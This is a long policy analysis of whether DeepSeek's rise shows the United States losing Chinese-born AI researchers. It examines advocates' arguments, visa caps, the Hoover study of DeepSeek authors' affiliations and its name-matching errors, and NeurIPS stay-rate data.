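# DeepSeek as an argument for keeping AI talent in the United States: the case made by high-skilled immigration advocates

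## What the advocates said about DeepSeek and immigration

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) company whose low-cost models unsettled American investors and politicians in January 2025. Some supporters of high-skilled immigration took the company as evidence that the United States was losing Chinese-born AI researchers it could have kept. They argue both for keeping foreign-born researchers who have already studied or worked in the country and for recruiting people who have never lived there. Most of these advocates work at think tanks. Some rely on DeepSeek much more than others, and some of the main documents in the debate contain no mention of it, even though they were written within months of the company's breakthrough.

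### The release and the reaction in Washington

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and R1, a model that reasons through problems in steps, on 20 January 2025. Both were free to download. The company also launched a free chatbot app, which quickly topped app-store rankings. That April, Tim Fist (2025), who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a research organisation focused on innovation, told Congress that DeepSeek had reported spending $5.6 million on computing to train V3. He put this at roughly a tenth of the cost of equivalent American models from eight months before.

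The Trump administration seemed as surprised as investors, according to Meyer (2025) in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* took R1 as a sign of how fast Chinese developers could work around American export controls on advanced chips, which were meant to hold Chinese laboratories back. In a statement to Congress, the R Street Institute called the release AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Fist found the comparison "technically misleading". Sputnik was a leap ahead with Soviet technology, whereas DeepSeek trailed the best American models by about eight months and depended on American chips and research. In GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment worried instead that China might come to lead in the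 free, useful models that companies around the world adopt.

Most of this alarm was about cost, chips and market share. Talent came up as one explanation for DeepSeek's success.

### From student visa to green card

Most skilled immigrants to the United States arrive on temporary visas and settle later. In *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, Jeremy Neufeld (2025), IFP's director of immigration policy, compares the system to a funnel that takes in far more people at the top than there are permanent places at the bottom. A Chinese student of AI usually starts on a student visa, works for a while under Optional Practical Training (OPT), moves to an H-1B work visa and then waits for an employment-based green card, which grants permanent residence. A researcher with a strong record can use an O-1A visa instead of the H-1B.

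| Status | What it allows | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| F-1 student visa, then OPT | Study, then one year of work, or three for graduates in science and engineering | None |
| H-1B | Specialised work for three years, renewable once, then yearly for people in the green-card queue | 85,000 for most private employers, of which 20,000 are for holders of American master's degrees or higher; none for universities and for non-profit or government research institutes |
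| O-1A | Work for people of proven extraordinary ability, for three years, then renewable yearly | None; about 10,000 people receive one each year |
| Employment-based green card | Permanent residence | About 140,000, including spouses and children, with a further limit per country of birth |

In spring 2025, employers registered more than 358,000 people for the 85,000 H-1B visas available under the cap, and a lottery chose among them. The green-card backlog is worse, with more than a million approved petitions and only about 60,000 cards a year going to the workers themselves. The per-country limit makes the wait longest for Indians, followed by Chinese. Neufeld cites a 2020 Congressional Research Service projection that the wait for Chinese applicants in the main advanced-degree category would grow by decades before 2030.

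Universities are exempt from the H-1B cap, and the O-1A visa has no cap. The lottery is therefore hardest on new graduates with few publications who want to join a company.

### The argument in five premises

At full strength, the argument from DeepSeek to visa reform runs like this:

1. Talented researchers drive progress in AI.
2. DeepSeek's success shows that China has such researchers.
3. Some of them studied or worked in the United States, or could have come.
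4. American visa rules, and hostility towards Chinese scientists, push them away.
5. Different rules would keep them.

Advocates were arguing well before R1 that talent matters, that visa rules drive people away, and that better rules would keep them in the United States. Those claims are about immigration in general, and only the claims about DeepSeek's own people depend on DeepSeek.

The "or" in the third premise joins two cases with different implications for policy. If DeepSeek's engineers once held American visas, the country failed to retain them, and a shorter green-card queue might have helped. If they never left China, a shorter queue would have helped only if the prospect of settling had drawn them to the United States.

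### Hart and Kraus make the link

Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, an international affairs think tank, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee ten days after R1 came out. "Let's steal their best engineers," she said, as Han reported in *US should ‘steal’ China’s best AI talent to keep pace, Senate hears*. She said of DeepSeek's models that "we'd be better off if the engineers behind that were working here". She added that Chinese students would first have to feel safe in America, and that the United States could beat Beijing on safety.

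Those few sentences cover most of the argument: DeepSeek has talented engineers, the United States could use them, and fear keeps them away. But stealing engineers means recruiting them, and the remarks don't show that any of DeepSeek's staff had tried to come to the United States or had left over a visa. Her remedy also concerned how the country treats Chinese scientists, which changing the H-1B cap would not settle.

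Ten months later, Jakub Kraus (2025) made the argument more fully in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, published in Lawfare, which covers national security and law. He calls DeepSeek "a telling example" of how much AI depends on skilled researchers. He reasons that the company had neither abundant computing power nor an unusually large amount of training data, so its main advantage "arguably lay in AI talent". He quotes two rivals, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote of "inscrutable wizards" at DeepSeek, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who called the team very talented. He also cites research from the Hoover Institution that put DeepSeek's core contributors level with OpenAI's researchers on some citation measures. Hoover itself urged Washington to compete harder for AI talent.

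The figures in Fist's testimony allow a rough check. He notes that, across the industry, the cost of developing a model at a fixed level of performance falls about fourfold a year. Over eight months, that trend alone would cut costs by a factor of about 2.5. This leaves a factor of about four in DeepSeek's tenfold saving, which good engineering could plausibly explain. The calculation relies on DeepSeek's own cost figure and an outside estimate of the computing behind one Anthropic model.

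Fist also dwells on DeepSeek's chips, which Kraus passes over. DeepSeek trained on chips from the American firm Nvidia, and its founder said the company's problem had been the embargo on high-end chips, never funding. Talent seems to have helped DeepSeek do more with the computing power it had, but computing power still mattered.

Kraus then turns to researchers who did come to America. By the estimates he cites, about 72 percent of elite AI researchers took their first degree outside the United States. Six of the eight inventors of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, were born abroad. Most of the things he says repel such people date from 2025: visa revocations, social-media vetting, cuts to science funding and a proposed four-year limit on student stays. Brookings' *Trump’s immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* cites a count of more than 300 students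 from China alone affected by visa revocations and related actions.

In a survey that Kraus reports, 18 percent of foreign students who planned to finish a PhD and stay said they would "definitely" not have chosen the United States under a four-year limit, and another 31 percent said "probably" not. Answers to hypothetical questions often overstate what people later do. Kraus concedes that early data for 2025 showed enrolment falling less than some observers had expected.

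The middle of Kraus's argument is weak because he never says that anyone at DeepSeek had studied or worked in the United States, or had wanted to. DeepSeek supports his claim that talent matters, but the rest of his article doesn't depend on the DeepSeek example.

### The case without DeepSeek

In March 2025, less than two months after R1's release, the White House was collecting public comments for an AI Action Plan. The submissions included a nine-page filing, *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025). Matthias Oschinski and Jacob Feldgoise, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote it with Neufeld of IFP and Sophie Alcorn, an immigration lawyer.

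The four begin by arguing that foreign talent is necessary for American dominance in AI, citing immigrant-founded startups and foreign-born PhDs. They say long waits and visa restrictions threaten that supply, and they propose eleven changes to protect it, from faster green-card processing to targeted recruitment. They describe China as a rival that trains more PhDs in science and engineering and runs its own recruitment schemes, but they never name DeepSeek. The closest they come is a proposal that the Defense Department might identify "targets at Chinese AI labs" to poach, which would recruit people for defence work rather than help graduates of American universities stay.

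The filing lists each signatory's employer, but no organisation signed it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) published the text four days later as *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), so it is fair to treat the document as part of IFP's programme. For CSET, it is safer to say that the filing gives the views of two researchers.

Other CSET staff did comment on DeepSeek. GZERO Media quoted Jack Corrigan in its February article on the company, and John Bansemer and Kyle Miller discussed R1 in a report for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (CSET, 2025). Corrigan also co-wrote the study from which the filing takes its stay rates, meaning the share of a graduating group still in the country after a set time. But his comment on DeepSeek and the study of PhD graduates do not show that CSET considers DeepSeek an argument for visa reform.

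Fist had the best opportunity of anyone to connect DeepSeek with immigration. He testified at the House Science Committee's hearing of 8 April 2025, "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive", and gave the last part of his testimony to talent. But his example of a lost scientist was Turkish. Erdal Arikan returned to Turkey after his PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Chinese firm Huawei later built his work on polar codes, a way of protecting data from errors, into 5G mobile networks. Fist asked the committee for tools to map AI talent worldwide, regular reports from federally supported scientists on outstanding foreign researchers, and a secure database of people worth recruiting. He said the committee should do this "not through immigration reform" but through the science agencies.

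That phrase is better read as a point about jurisdiction than as a rejection of reform, since Fist was telling a science committee what it had the power to do, and his colleague Neufeld wants Congress to issue more green cards. Neufeld also tells Arikan's story in a chapter published in October 2025, adding that Arikan wanted to stay and left because he could not get a green card. Neufeld does not mention DeepSeek either. The preference for Arikan is understandable, because his case provides a named person who wanted to remain in the United States and could not, which Hart and Kraus do not provide.

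The National Foundation for American Policy (NFAP), a research group in Virginia that favours more open immigration, bases much of its case on company founders. Before DeepSeek's rise, NFAP's *New Research* (2023) reported that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of the 43 top American AI companies, or 65 percent. IFP repeated the count in April 2025 and found 25 of 42, or 60 percent, according to Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025). NFAP's *New Research* (2026) reported that 455 of 775 private startups worth at least $1 billion, or 59 percent, had at least one immigrant founder. More than half of those 455 have no native-born founder, so the result does not merely reflect large founding teams that include one immigrant.

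The founder counts are weak evidence about DeepSeek. They cover only people who ended up in the United States and succeeded there, so they cannot show how many others went elsewhere. Few of the founders are Chinese. Immigrants from China founded two of the 43 AI companies on the 2023 list, while immigrants from India founded ten. Of the billion-dollar startups counted in 2026, immigrants from China founded 41. Founding a company is also a different job from the model research that made DeepSeek famous.

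The National Foundation for American Policy (NFAP) makes an argument about visas that is more relevant to AI researchers. Its *An Analysis of the Proposed Rule on H-1B Selection* (2025) criticizes a plan to weight the H-1B lottery by four official wage levels, giving a senior position four entries and an entry-level position one. The government estimates that the plan lowers the chance of selection from 29.59 to 15.29 percent at the entry level and raises it to 61.16 percent at the top level. The Department of Homeland Security adopted the plan without changes in December 2025, starting with the 2026 lottery.

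In *DHS Finalizes Controversial Immigration Rule On H-1B Lottery*, NFAP's executive director, Stuart Anderson (2025), objected that companies would now find it easier to hire a foreign senior manager than a promising new graduate in AI. He had already told ABC News that the administration's $100,000 fee on H-1B applications would discourage talented foreigners.

Part of the objection to the lottery holds up well. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Effects of the New (March 2026) H-1B Visa Lottery* (2026) finds that many workers at the lowest wage level earn as much as workers one or two levels up, so the levels are a poor guide to pay, let alone skill. NFAP's claim that 90 percent of students fall in the bottom two levels is less reliable, because it comes from 170 cases at one law firm. Of those students, 37 percent were at the second level, where the chance of selection rises slightly,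 to 30.58 percent, so the loss falls on the 53 percent at entry level, still a large group.

None of these NFAP documents mentions DeepSeek, and any statement by Anderson that ties the company to visa rules remains untraced.

### The same event as a case for fewer visas

Restrictionists drew the opposite lesson from the same week's news. The Federalist's *The New AI Race With China* (2025) appeared the day before Hart testified. It begins with Nvidia's recent single-day loss of nearly $600 billion in market value, then dismisses DeepSeek's reported costs as probable lies. It favors theft as the explanation, claiming that Chinese nationals on H-1B visas carry American technology home, and concludes that President Trump should crack down on H-1Bs for them.

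The worry has a basis. In March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, with stealing hundreds of files on the company's AI. Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had improperly obtained OpenAI's data. But the article identifies no H-1B worker who passed anything to DeepSeek. Its main statistic is that Chinese nationals made up 90 percent of the perpetrators in a list of Chinese espionage cases. Any such list would show a share close to that, and the figure doesn't measure how often Chinese visa holders spy.

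Kraus accepts that a few Chinese researchers might steal secrets, and proposes to address the risk with vetting and better security inside the companies. He adds that China is already so close behind that copying would bring it only limited gains. This last argument is weak, because a close follower may be best placed to use a stolen method. Kraus is more candid about jobs, writing that foreign researchers may compete with some Americans for work and that policymakers face a trade-off between leading the industry and reserving more of its jobs for the native-born.

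By the time he wrote, the administration had shown little interest in either side of that trade-off. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said that nobody on the AI team would work on immigration policy. In July 2025 an interviewer asked the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, how the government planned to recruit the world's best AI talent, and he talked mostly about electricians and heating technicians.

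## The career records of DeepSeek's researchers

Hart wanted America to recruit DeepSeek's engineers, and The Federalist wanted fewer visas for people like them, but neither said how many of those engineers had ever lived in the United States. Amy Zegart, a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Emerson Johnston, then a Stanford master's student in international policy, tried to count them in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), which traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. More than half appeared never to have left China, and about a quarter had some tie to an American institution. The finding about people who never left looks sound, but the American share is probably too high because the catalogue the study used sometimes mixes up people who have the same name.

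### How the study traced 223 authors

DeepSeek published the five papers, which list 223 people in total, between January 2024 and January 2025. In February 2025 Zegart and Johnston looked up each name in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers and authors, and found profiles for 211 people. Ten of those profiles listed no institution. For the other 201 people, they wrote scripts that put each person's institutions in date order and sorted them by country.

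OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* explains that the catalogue takes institutions from the affiliations printed on papers. A "year in the United States" therefore means a year in which some paper under a person's name carried an American affiliation. Someone who took an American master's degree but published nothing there would not show up as having been in the United States. The lists also included people who were not researchers. Of the 197 people named on the V3 paper, 47 worked in data annotation, business or compliance.

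Of the 201 people, 111 had only Chinese affiliations and 49 had at least one American one. The other 41 had ties to foreign countries but not to the United States. By the study's count, 31 of the 49 spent only one year in the United States, nine spent two to four years, and nine spent five years or more. In 2025, 15 of the 49 still had an American affiliation, including only three of the nine who had stayed longest.

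In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two authors, which added the papers for DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five or more years in the United States | 9 | 13 |

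The share of authors with an American tie seems to have risen, but the update has no affiliations for 85 of its 356 authors, compared with 22 of 223 the year before. People without a known affiliation tend to be junior staff with few papers. Of all listed authors, 22 percent had a known American tie in both years.

### Retention and independence

The update divides the challenge for American policy into two problems. One is retention, because some people train in the United States and then leave. The other is independence, because some people become leading AI researchers without ever coming to the country. Faster green cards help mainly with retention.

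The update reports that 70.3 percent of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China. That group includes people who went to countries other than the United States, so the figure is not a return rate from America. The update also finds that the length of an American stay did not predict whether someone remained. If that were true of Chinese researchers in general, it would weaken reformers' case for giving people more time to establish themselves. But only 13 people had stayed five years or more. And since everyone in the sample co-wrote a DeepSeek paper, it leaves out most of those who settled in America for good, which could hide a real link between long stays and settling.

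Ryan Allen, who studies international education at Soka University of America, identified 13 advisers from the online biographies of DeepSeek staff (*DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, 2025). Eight had taken all their degrees in China, and only three had an American doctorate. Allen had expected to find that researchers with purely Chinese careers still owed their training indirectly to the United States, through professors who had studied there.

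Four of the 13 advisers were current or former Microsoft researchers, and at least one DeepSeek author had a long internship at Microsoft Research Asia. As Allen points out, an intern there need never enter the United States, so visa rules would not have affected that kind of training.

Zegart and Johnston think Washington should respond to both problems, but their advice is general. In their policy brief, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), they repeat the call to compete harder for foreign talent and add a call for better science and mathematics teaching in schools. They recommend no particular change to visas or green cards. The brief gives the share of authors with any Chinese affiliation as 89 percent, while the full paper gives 98 percent (197 of 201).

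### How many could easier visas have kept?

The 2025 figures set a rough ceiling on what easier visas could have achieved. A cautious count includes only people who stayed at least two years, assuming that those who stayed one year were usually visitors with a place to return to. That gives 18 people, or 9 percent of the 201 researchers. Counting everyone with any American affiliation gives 49 people, or 24 percent.

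Both counts depend on the assumptions that the affiliations are right, that each person was physically in the country, and that all would have stayed if the rules had been easier. The last assumption is very generous, since some people would have gone home whatever visa they held.

Both counts also include people who had not left the United States, according to the same data. Without the 15 who still had American affiliations, the wider count falls to 34 people, or 17 percent. At least three of the 18 in the cautious count were still in the United States, which lowers that count to at most 15, or 7 percent.

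Some DeepSeek authors may have wanted to come to America but failed to get a visa, or never applied because they expected to be refused. Publication records don't show this, so the ceiling applies only to keeping people who had already arrived.

### When two researchers share a name

Many of the affiliations are doubtful. The 49 authors with American ties had links to 65 institutions in 26 states, including unlikely ones for an AI company's researchers, such as Boston Children's Hospital, the drug makers Pfizer and Amgen, a cancer centre in Houston, a fuel-cell manufacturer and Zero to Three, a charity for young children. The list also includes ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers.

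In a Hoover podcast discussion of the study (Economy and Zegart, 2025), Zegart noted the spread of affiliations and said she would have expected DeepSeek's authors to cluster in the top computer science departments. She took the medical affiliations as real and said some authors had been in medical or bioengineering programmes. Her host, Elizabeth Economy, suggested that this reflected the founder's practice of hiring from different fields.

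Hiring across fields might explain a few of these records, but mistaken identity explains the list better. People who write papers for DeepSeek normally work there, so nearly all of them should have a Chinese affiliation. Yet the study lists four authors who had apparently never studied or worked in China, and it places 15 at American institutions in 2025. A former intern who had gone abroad to study could have such a record, but that is less likely for Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang, who the study says remained in the United States, because both co-wrote all five papers.

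The study places DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States. But Allen reports that Liang earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University, and the Chinese news magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025) states that he never studied abroad. Neither biography mentions an American career.

Similar trouble affects the nine people with the longest American stays, of whom the study names three:

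- Minghua Zhang has more than a decade of affiliations with the State University of New York and Stony Brook University. Stony Brook University's *Minghua Zhang* describes a climate scientist who joined the university in 1988 and became a dean. He also spent a sabbatical year in China, according to Dunaief, in *SBU’s Minghua Zhang fine-tunes climate model for Southern Great Plains*, which would fit the back-and-forth career that the study reports. He is very unlikely to have helped build DeepSeek's models.
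- Zhenda Xie supposedly spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a scientific society for optics. Xie, in *Zhenda Xie 解振达*, his own web page, gives a different history: a first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2018, then a doctorate from Tsinghua University in 2023, with an internship at Microsoft Research Asia throughout. The American record probably belongs to an optics researcher with the same name.
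- B. Zhang has ties to the University of Southern California from 2007 to 2022. An initial and one of China's commonest surnames are little to go on. Xinmin Weekly also reports that DeepSeek has an unwritten rule against hiring anyone with more than eight years' experience, which such a person would break.

OpenAlex uses a machine-learning model to match papers to people, based on the similarity of names, shared co-authors, institutions, research topics, citation patterns and, where available, ORCID numbers. OpenAlex acknowledges that this process can split one person's papers across several profiles or merge several people's papers into one. It warns that even two authors with different ORCID numbers can end up in the same profile.

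Researchers with Chinese names are especially likely to have their records merged, because many names that differ in Chinese characters look identical in the Latin alphabet. In tests reported in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026), a matching method made no false matches on a set of names in Chinese characters, but only 95.3 percent of its matches on a romanised set were correct. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites an extreme case, an OpenAlex profile for one Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications.

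General tests of OpenAlex have had mixed results. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, compared its profiles with checked publication lists for 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They judged its precision "not high" in any of the regions, and cited a profile for a Zhiguo Zhang that listed three unrelated sets of institutions, probably belonging to three people. By contrast, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that 96 percent of the records were correct in a hand check of 100 machine-learning authors. Those authors had published at two leading conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer Chinese researchers attended, so the check is a poor guide to the accuracy of records for an almost entirely Chinese team.

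Zegart and Johnston also collected their data at an unlucky time, in February 2025, one month after OpenAlex was due to fix a set of matching errors. Priem (2024), in *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, had told users in October 2024 that a new link to ORCID had introduced the errors. He called the bugs relatively rare but said that their effects spread through the system.

### What merged profiles do to the American share

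Merging can only add affiliations to a profile. If a DeepSeek engineer who has never left China is credited with one paper by a namesake in Texas, he moves from the Chinese-only group to the group with an American tie. One stray paper is enough to create a one-year stay, and the study records one-year stays for 31 of the 49. Splitting has the opposite effect because it can hide a real American stay, and stays that produced no papers are missed too. But the hospitals and drug companies suggest that merging is the bigger problem, so the true share with only Chinese careers is probably above 55 percent and the true American share below 24 percent.

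Zegart and Johnston stress that the authors with American ties were among the most accomplished, with a median of 565 citations, compared with 249 for all the authors they could trace. Mistakenly merging different people's records into one profile could by itself produce that pattern, because a merged profile tends to have more citations as well as more countries. Such errors also weaken the comparison with OpenAI that Kraus used to show DeepSeek's talent, although they could have raised OpenAI's figures too.

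Allen's manual search suggests roughly how large the error is. He looked up 31 people, mostly core contributors to DeepSeek's papers and staff who had since left, and found the education of 22. Only one, Xingchao Liu, had an American degree, a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin. Another had been a visiting student at Stanford, and a third, Zizheng Pan, had interned at Nvidia. Three of the 22, or 14 percent, therefore had an American tie. At that rate, about 27 of the 201 people in the Hoover study would have one, instead of 49.

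The sample is too small to be conclusive, and Liu and Pan were included because of a paper on image models that is not among Hoover's five. Allen also could not trace nine of the 31, but his approach avoids the namesake problem because he read people's own biographies and profiles. Liang went further than either study, saying that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from overseas, as Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* reports. He had an obvious interest in presenting DeepSeek's success as home-grown, but Allen's findings are closer to Liang's account than to the claim that a quarter of the staff had American careers.

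Removing Liang, Xie and Minghua Zhang from the American group would lower the 24 percent ceiling by only about one point. The larger concern is that others among the remaining 46 may not belong there either. Until all of them have been checked against their biographies, 24 percent is best treated as a high estimate. The 9 percent figure is no more reliable as a minimum, because at least two of the 18 people it counts are probably namesakes.

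### Why did they leave?

Even a complete list of affiliations would not explain why anyone left, because it omits visa refusals, job offers and family circumstances such as a parent's illness. The same sequence of affiliations could belong to a student who always planned to go home, one who got a better offer, or one who lost the H-1B lottery, so it does not establish the "strategic national investment" in sending researchers abroad that Zegart and Johnston describe. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the reasons for such returns "varied and often personal".

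Pan, whose case is the best documented, took his doctorate at Monash University in Australia and interned at Nvidia in 2023. According to *The Rise of DeepSeek Partially Tied to Chinese Talents’ New Career Choice* (Sun, 2025), he then chose to join DeepSeek, at the time a little-known startup, rather than stay in Silicon Valley. His mentor at Nvidia, Zhiding Yu, praised him publicly and wrote that China's best people "don’t have to succeed only in a U.S. company".

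Sun attributes moves like this to lower living costs, being near family and the chance to take on important work early in a career, citing people who know the Chinese technology industry. Sun does not quote Pan on his own motives. DeepSeek also offered freedom to choose projects, ample computing power and, according to a Chinese press report that Sun cites, better pay than ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Sun says that visa restrictions and hostility to immigrants have made it harder for Silicon Valley to recruit, but does not connect either with Pan's decision.

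Visa rules could still have affected him. Because he had studied in Australia, he was not eligible for Optional Practical Training or the H-1B visas reserved for holders of American degrees. To keep him for long, Nvidia would probably have had to enter him in the general H-1B lottery or show that he qualified for an O-1A visa. No published account suggests that Nvidia tried to keep him and failed.

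Liu is closer to the kind of researcher reformers usually have in mind. His doctorate from Texas would normally have made him eligible for Optional Practical Training. Allen records where Liu studied, but not why he joined DeepSeek.

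## Where Chinese-born AI researchers work, and why some leave

Pan and Liu attracted attention because both ended up at DeepSeek. A classmate who earned the same degree and then joined Google would not appear in any study of DeepSeek's authors. Social scientists call this problem selection on the outcome, and it also affects the counts of immigrant founders.

A Chinese firm's staff list can't show what share of Chinese students leave the United States after finishing AI doctorates there. Suppose that 100 students graduate, 90 take jobs in the United States, and the other 10 join the same Chinese firm. The firm's staff would include 10 people with American doctorates who all went home, even though the United States kept 90 percent of the class. The list would look the same if the class had numbered 20 and half had left.

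Zegart and Johnston nevertheless treat DeepSeek's success as an "early-warning signal" that America's talent advantage is shrinking. But neither their first count nor the longer one from the Hoover Institution (2026) can show whether America is keeping fewer of the people it trains, because neither starts with a sample of people who were in America.

### Eighty-seven of 100 stayed

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), by Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, used a dataset of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. Sheehan had helped the Paulson Institute, another think tank, build the dataset. Of the 675 researchers, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were doing research at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of those 100 were still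 at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone to other countries.

Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or working as postdocs. Sheehan found it "honestly quite surprising" that the country had kept so many, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

The study covers only 100 people. If they were a random draw from a larger population, that population's true stay rate would probably lie between 79 and 92 percent. A first degree in China is a rough stand-in for birthplace, and it misses Chinese-born researchers who came to America for college. More importantly, NeurIPS authors are among the people most likely to qualify for an O-1A visa or a green card for extraordinary ability. A new master's graduate who depends on the H-1B lottery could have much worse odds of staying.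 The study also ends in 2025, too early to capture the full effect of that year's visa changes.

Older studies of broader groups, several of them from the Georgetown centre CSET, also found that most people stayed. Simon (2026) adds figures from the National Science Foundation in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*. He wrote the brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy.

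| Group | When measured | Still in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign PhD graduates in science and engineering, each class since 2000 | 2017 | At least 65% | *Strengthening America’s AI Workforce* |
| Foreign AI graduates | After graduation | 80% | CSET |
| Chinese AI PhD graduates | Five years after graduation | 91% | CSET |
| Chinese PhD graduates in science and engineering, 2017–19 | 2023 | 83% | Simon |
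| NeurIPS 2019 authors with Chinese first degrees, at American institutions | 2025 | 87% | Sheehan and Zhuang |

The 65 percent is a minimum for graduates from all countries, some of whom had finished 17 years earlier, so the higher rates below it don't show an improvement. It is also hard to tell whether the 83 percent marks a decline, because Simon gives the earlier five-year rate for Chinese graduates as 85 to 95 percent in his text, but the scale on his chart of five-year rates runs only from 76 to 84 percent.

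A high stay rate can hide other losses. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce*, a filing by researchers at CSET and the Institute for Progress, cites evidence that long visa backlogs push scientists away from companies and into universities, where H-1B visas are easier to get. Some of the 40 professors may have preferred to work at a company or a startup. The filing also reports that the share of foreign students who apply for another immigration status after an American degree has fallen by more than 30 percent since 2007. That figure covers students at every level, and doctoral stay rates would not show the decline.

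Of the ten who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded startups. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author of widely cited papers, and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American startups now build on its Kimi models.

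Yang fits the advocates' argument better than most of DeepSeek's staff, since he spent years in America and went on to lead a rival company. According to the filing, founding a company is difficult on a temporary visa, which might have mattered to him. But Sheehan and Zhuang do not report that he tried to stay, or that a visa problem made him leave.

### More of the field never leaves China

Sheehan and Zhuang began with people already in America, so their stay rate does not measure how many others came later. The best evidence on later arrivals is Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's count of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. They used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 authors, about 40 percent of the total, and compared them with the smaller samples from earlier years.

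| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China, among those with Chinese first degrees | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 column comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, who put the 2022 shares at 28 percent for China and 42 percent for the United States. A gap of a few points therefore means little, but the overall shift is far larger.

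The last row reflects rapid growth in the number of Chinese researchers working at home, not a sharp fall in the number going abroad. Multiplying it by the first row gives shares of all authors. Researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked in China made up about 11 percent of all authors in 2019, 26 percent in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. Those who worked elsewhere made up about 18, 20 and 18 percent, so their number grew roughly in line with the conference.

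Two explanations fit these figures, separately or together. Some talented students who would once have gone to America may now stay in China. Or Chinese universities may be producing many more researchers good enough for NeurIPS, including people who would never have emigrated. American visa policy could win back some of the first group but would have little effect on the second.

Ma and Yang suggest that Chinese graduates can now find jobs more easily in China's AI industry, and that tighter American visa rules have made it harder for them to leave, especially for graduate students in science and engineering. Their count doesn't test either explanation.

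Student numbers give some support to the idea that fewer people are coming. Simon writes that Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at about 372,000 in 2019, and his breakdown by subject implies a total of about 266,000 in 2024–25. That is a fall of more than a quarter, but the figures include undergraduates and students of every subject, and the pandemic caused part of the fall.

A fall in arrivals would take years to show up in the number of researchers. The 13 departures among Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers amount to a little over 2 percent a year. At that rate, a country with 1,000 such researchers needs about 23 new ones a year to keep the number steady. If arrivals dropped from 60 a year to ten, the stay rate would not change, and the total would shrink by only about 1 percent in the first year. Newcomers also often spend five years or more on a doctorate, so students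 who did not arrive in 2020 would not have reached the job market until around 2025.

The pool of Chinese AI researchers in the United States shows little sign of shrinking so far. Among NeurIPS authors who work in the United States, the share with first degrees from China rose four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, from a Paulson Institute figure of 38 percent. The Carnegie Endowment also counted about 30 researchers from China working in America for every American working in China, down from 46 in 2022.

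The Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (2026), also by Zegart and Johnston, warns that America's advantages over China in scientific and technical talent are narrowing rapidly. For AI, the NeurIPS counts support the warning about China's growth, but they give much less support to the idea that America is losing the Chinese researchers it already has.

### Meta's superintelligence team

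Meta's hiring in 2025 shows how much one American company relies on these researchers. That summer the company formed Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited two dozen researchers from rivals such as Google and OpenAI, with pay packages reportedly worth up to $1 billion over several years. According to City Journal, a leaked staff list showed 44 people, of whom 33 were born abroad and 21 were Chinese.

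The list is skewed in the opposite direction from DeepSeek's, because everyone on it joined an American company. Many of the recruits also came from other American employers, so Meta was mostly moving talent within the country. The list is better evidence of Meta's dependence on Chinese researchers. If the 21 on the list had not been in the United States, Meta would have had to replace almost half the team.

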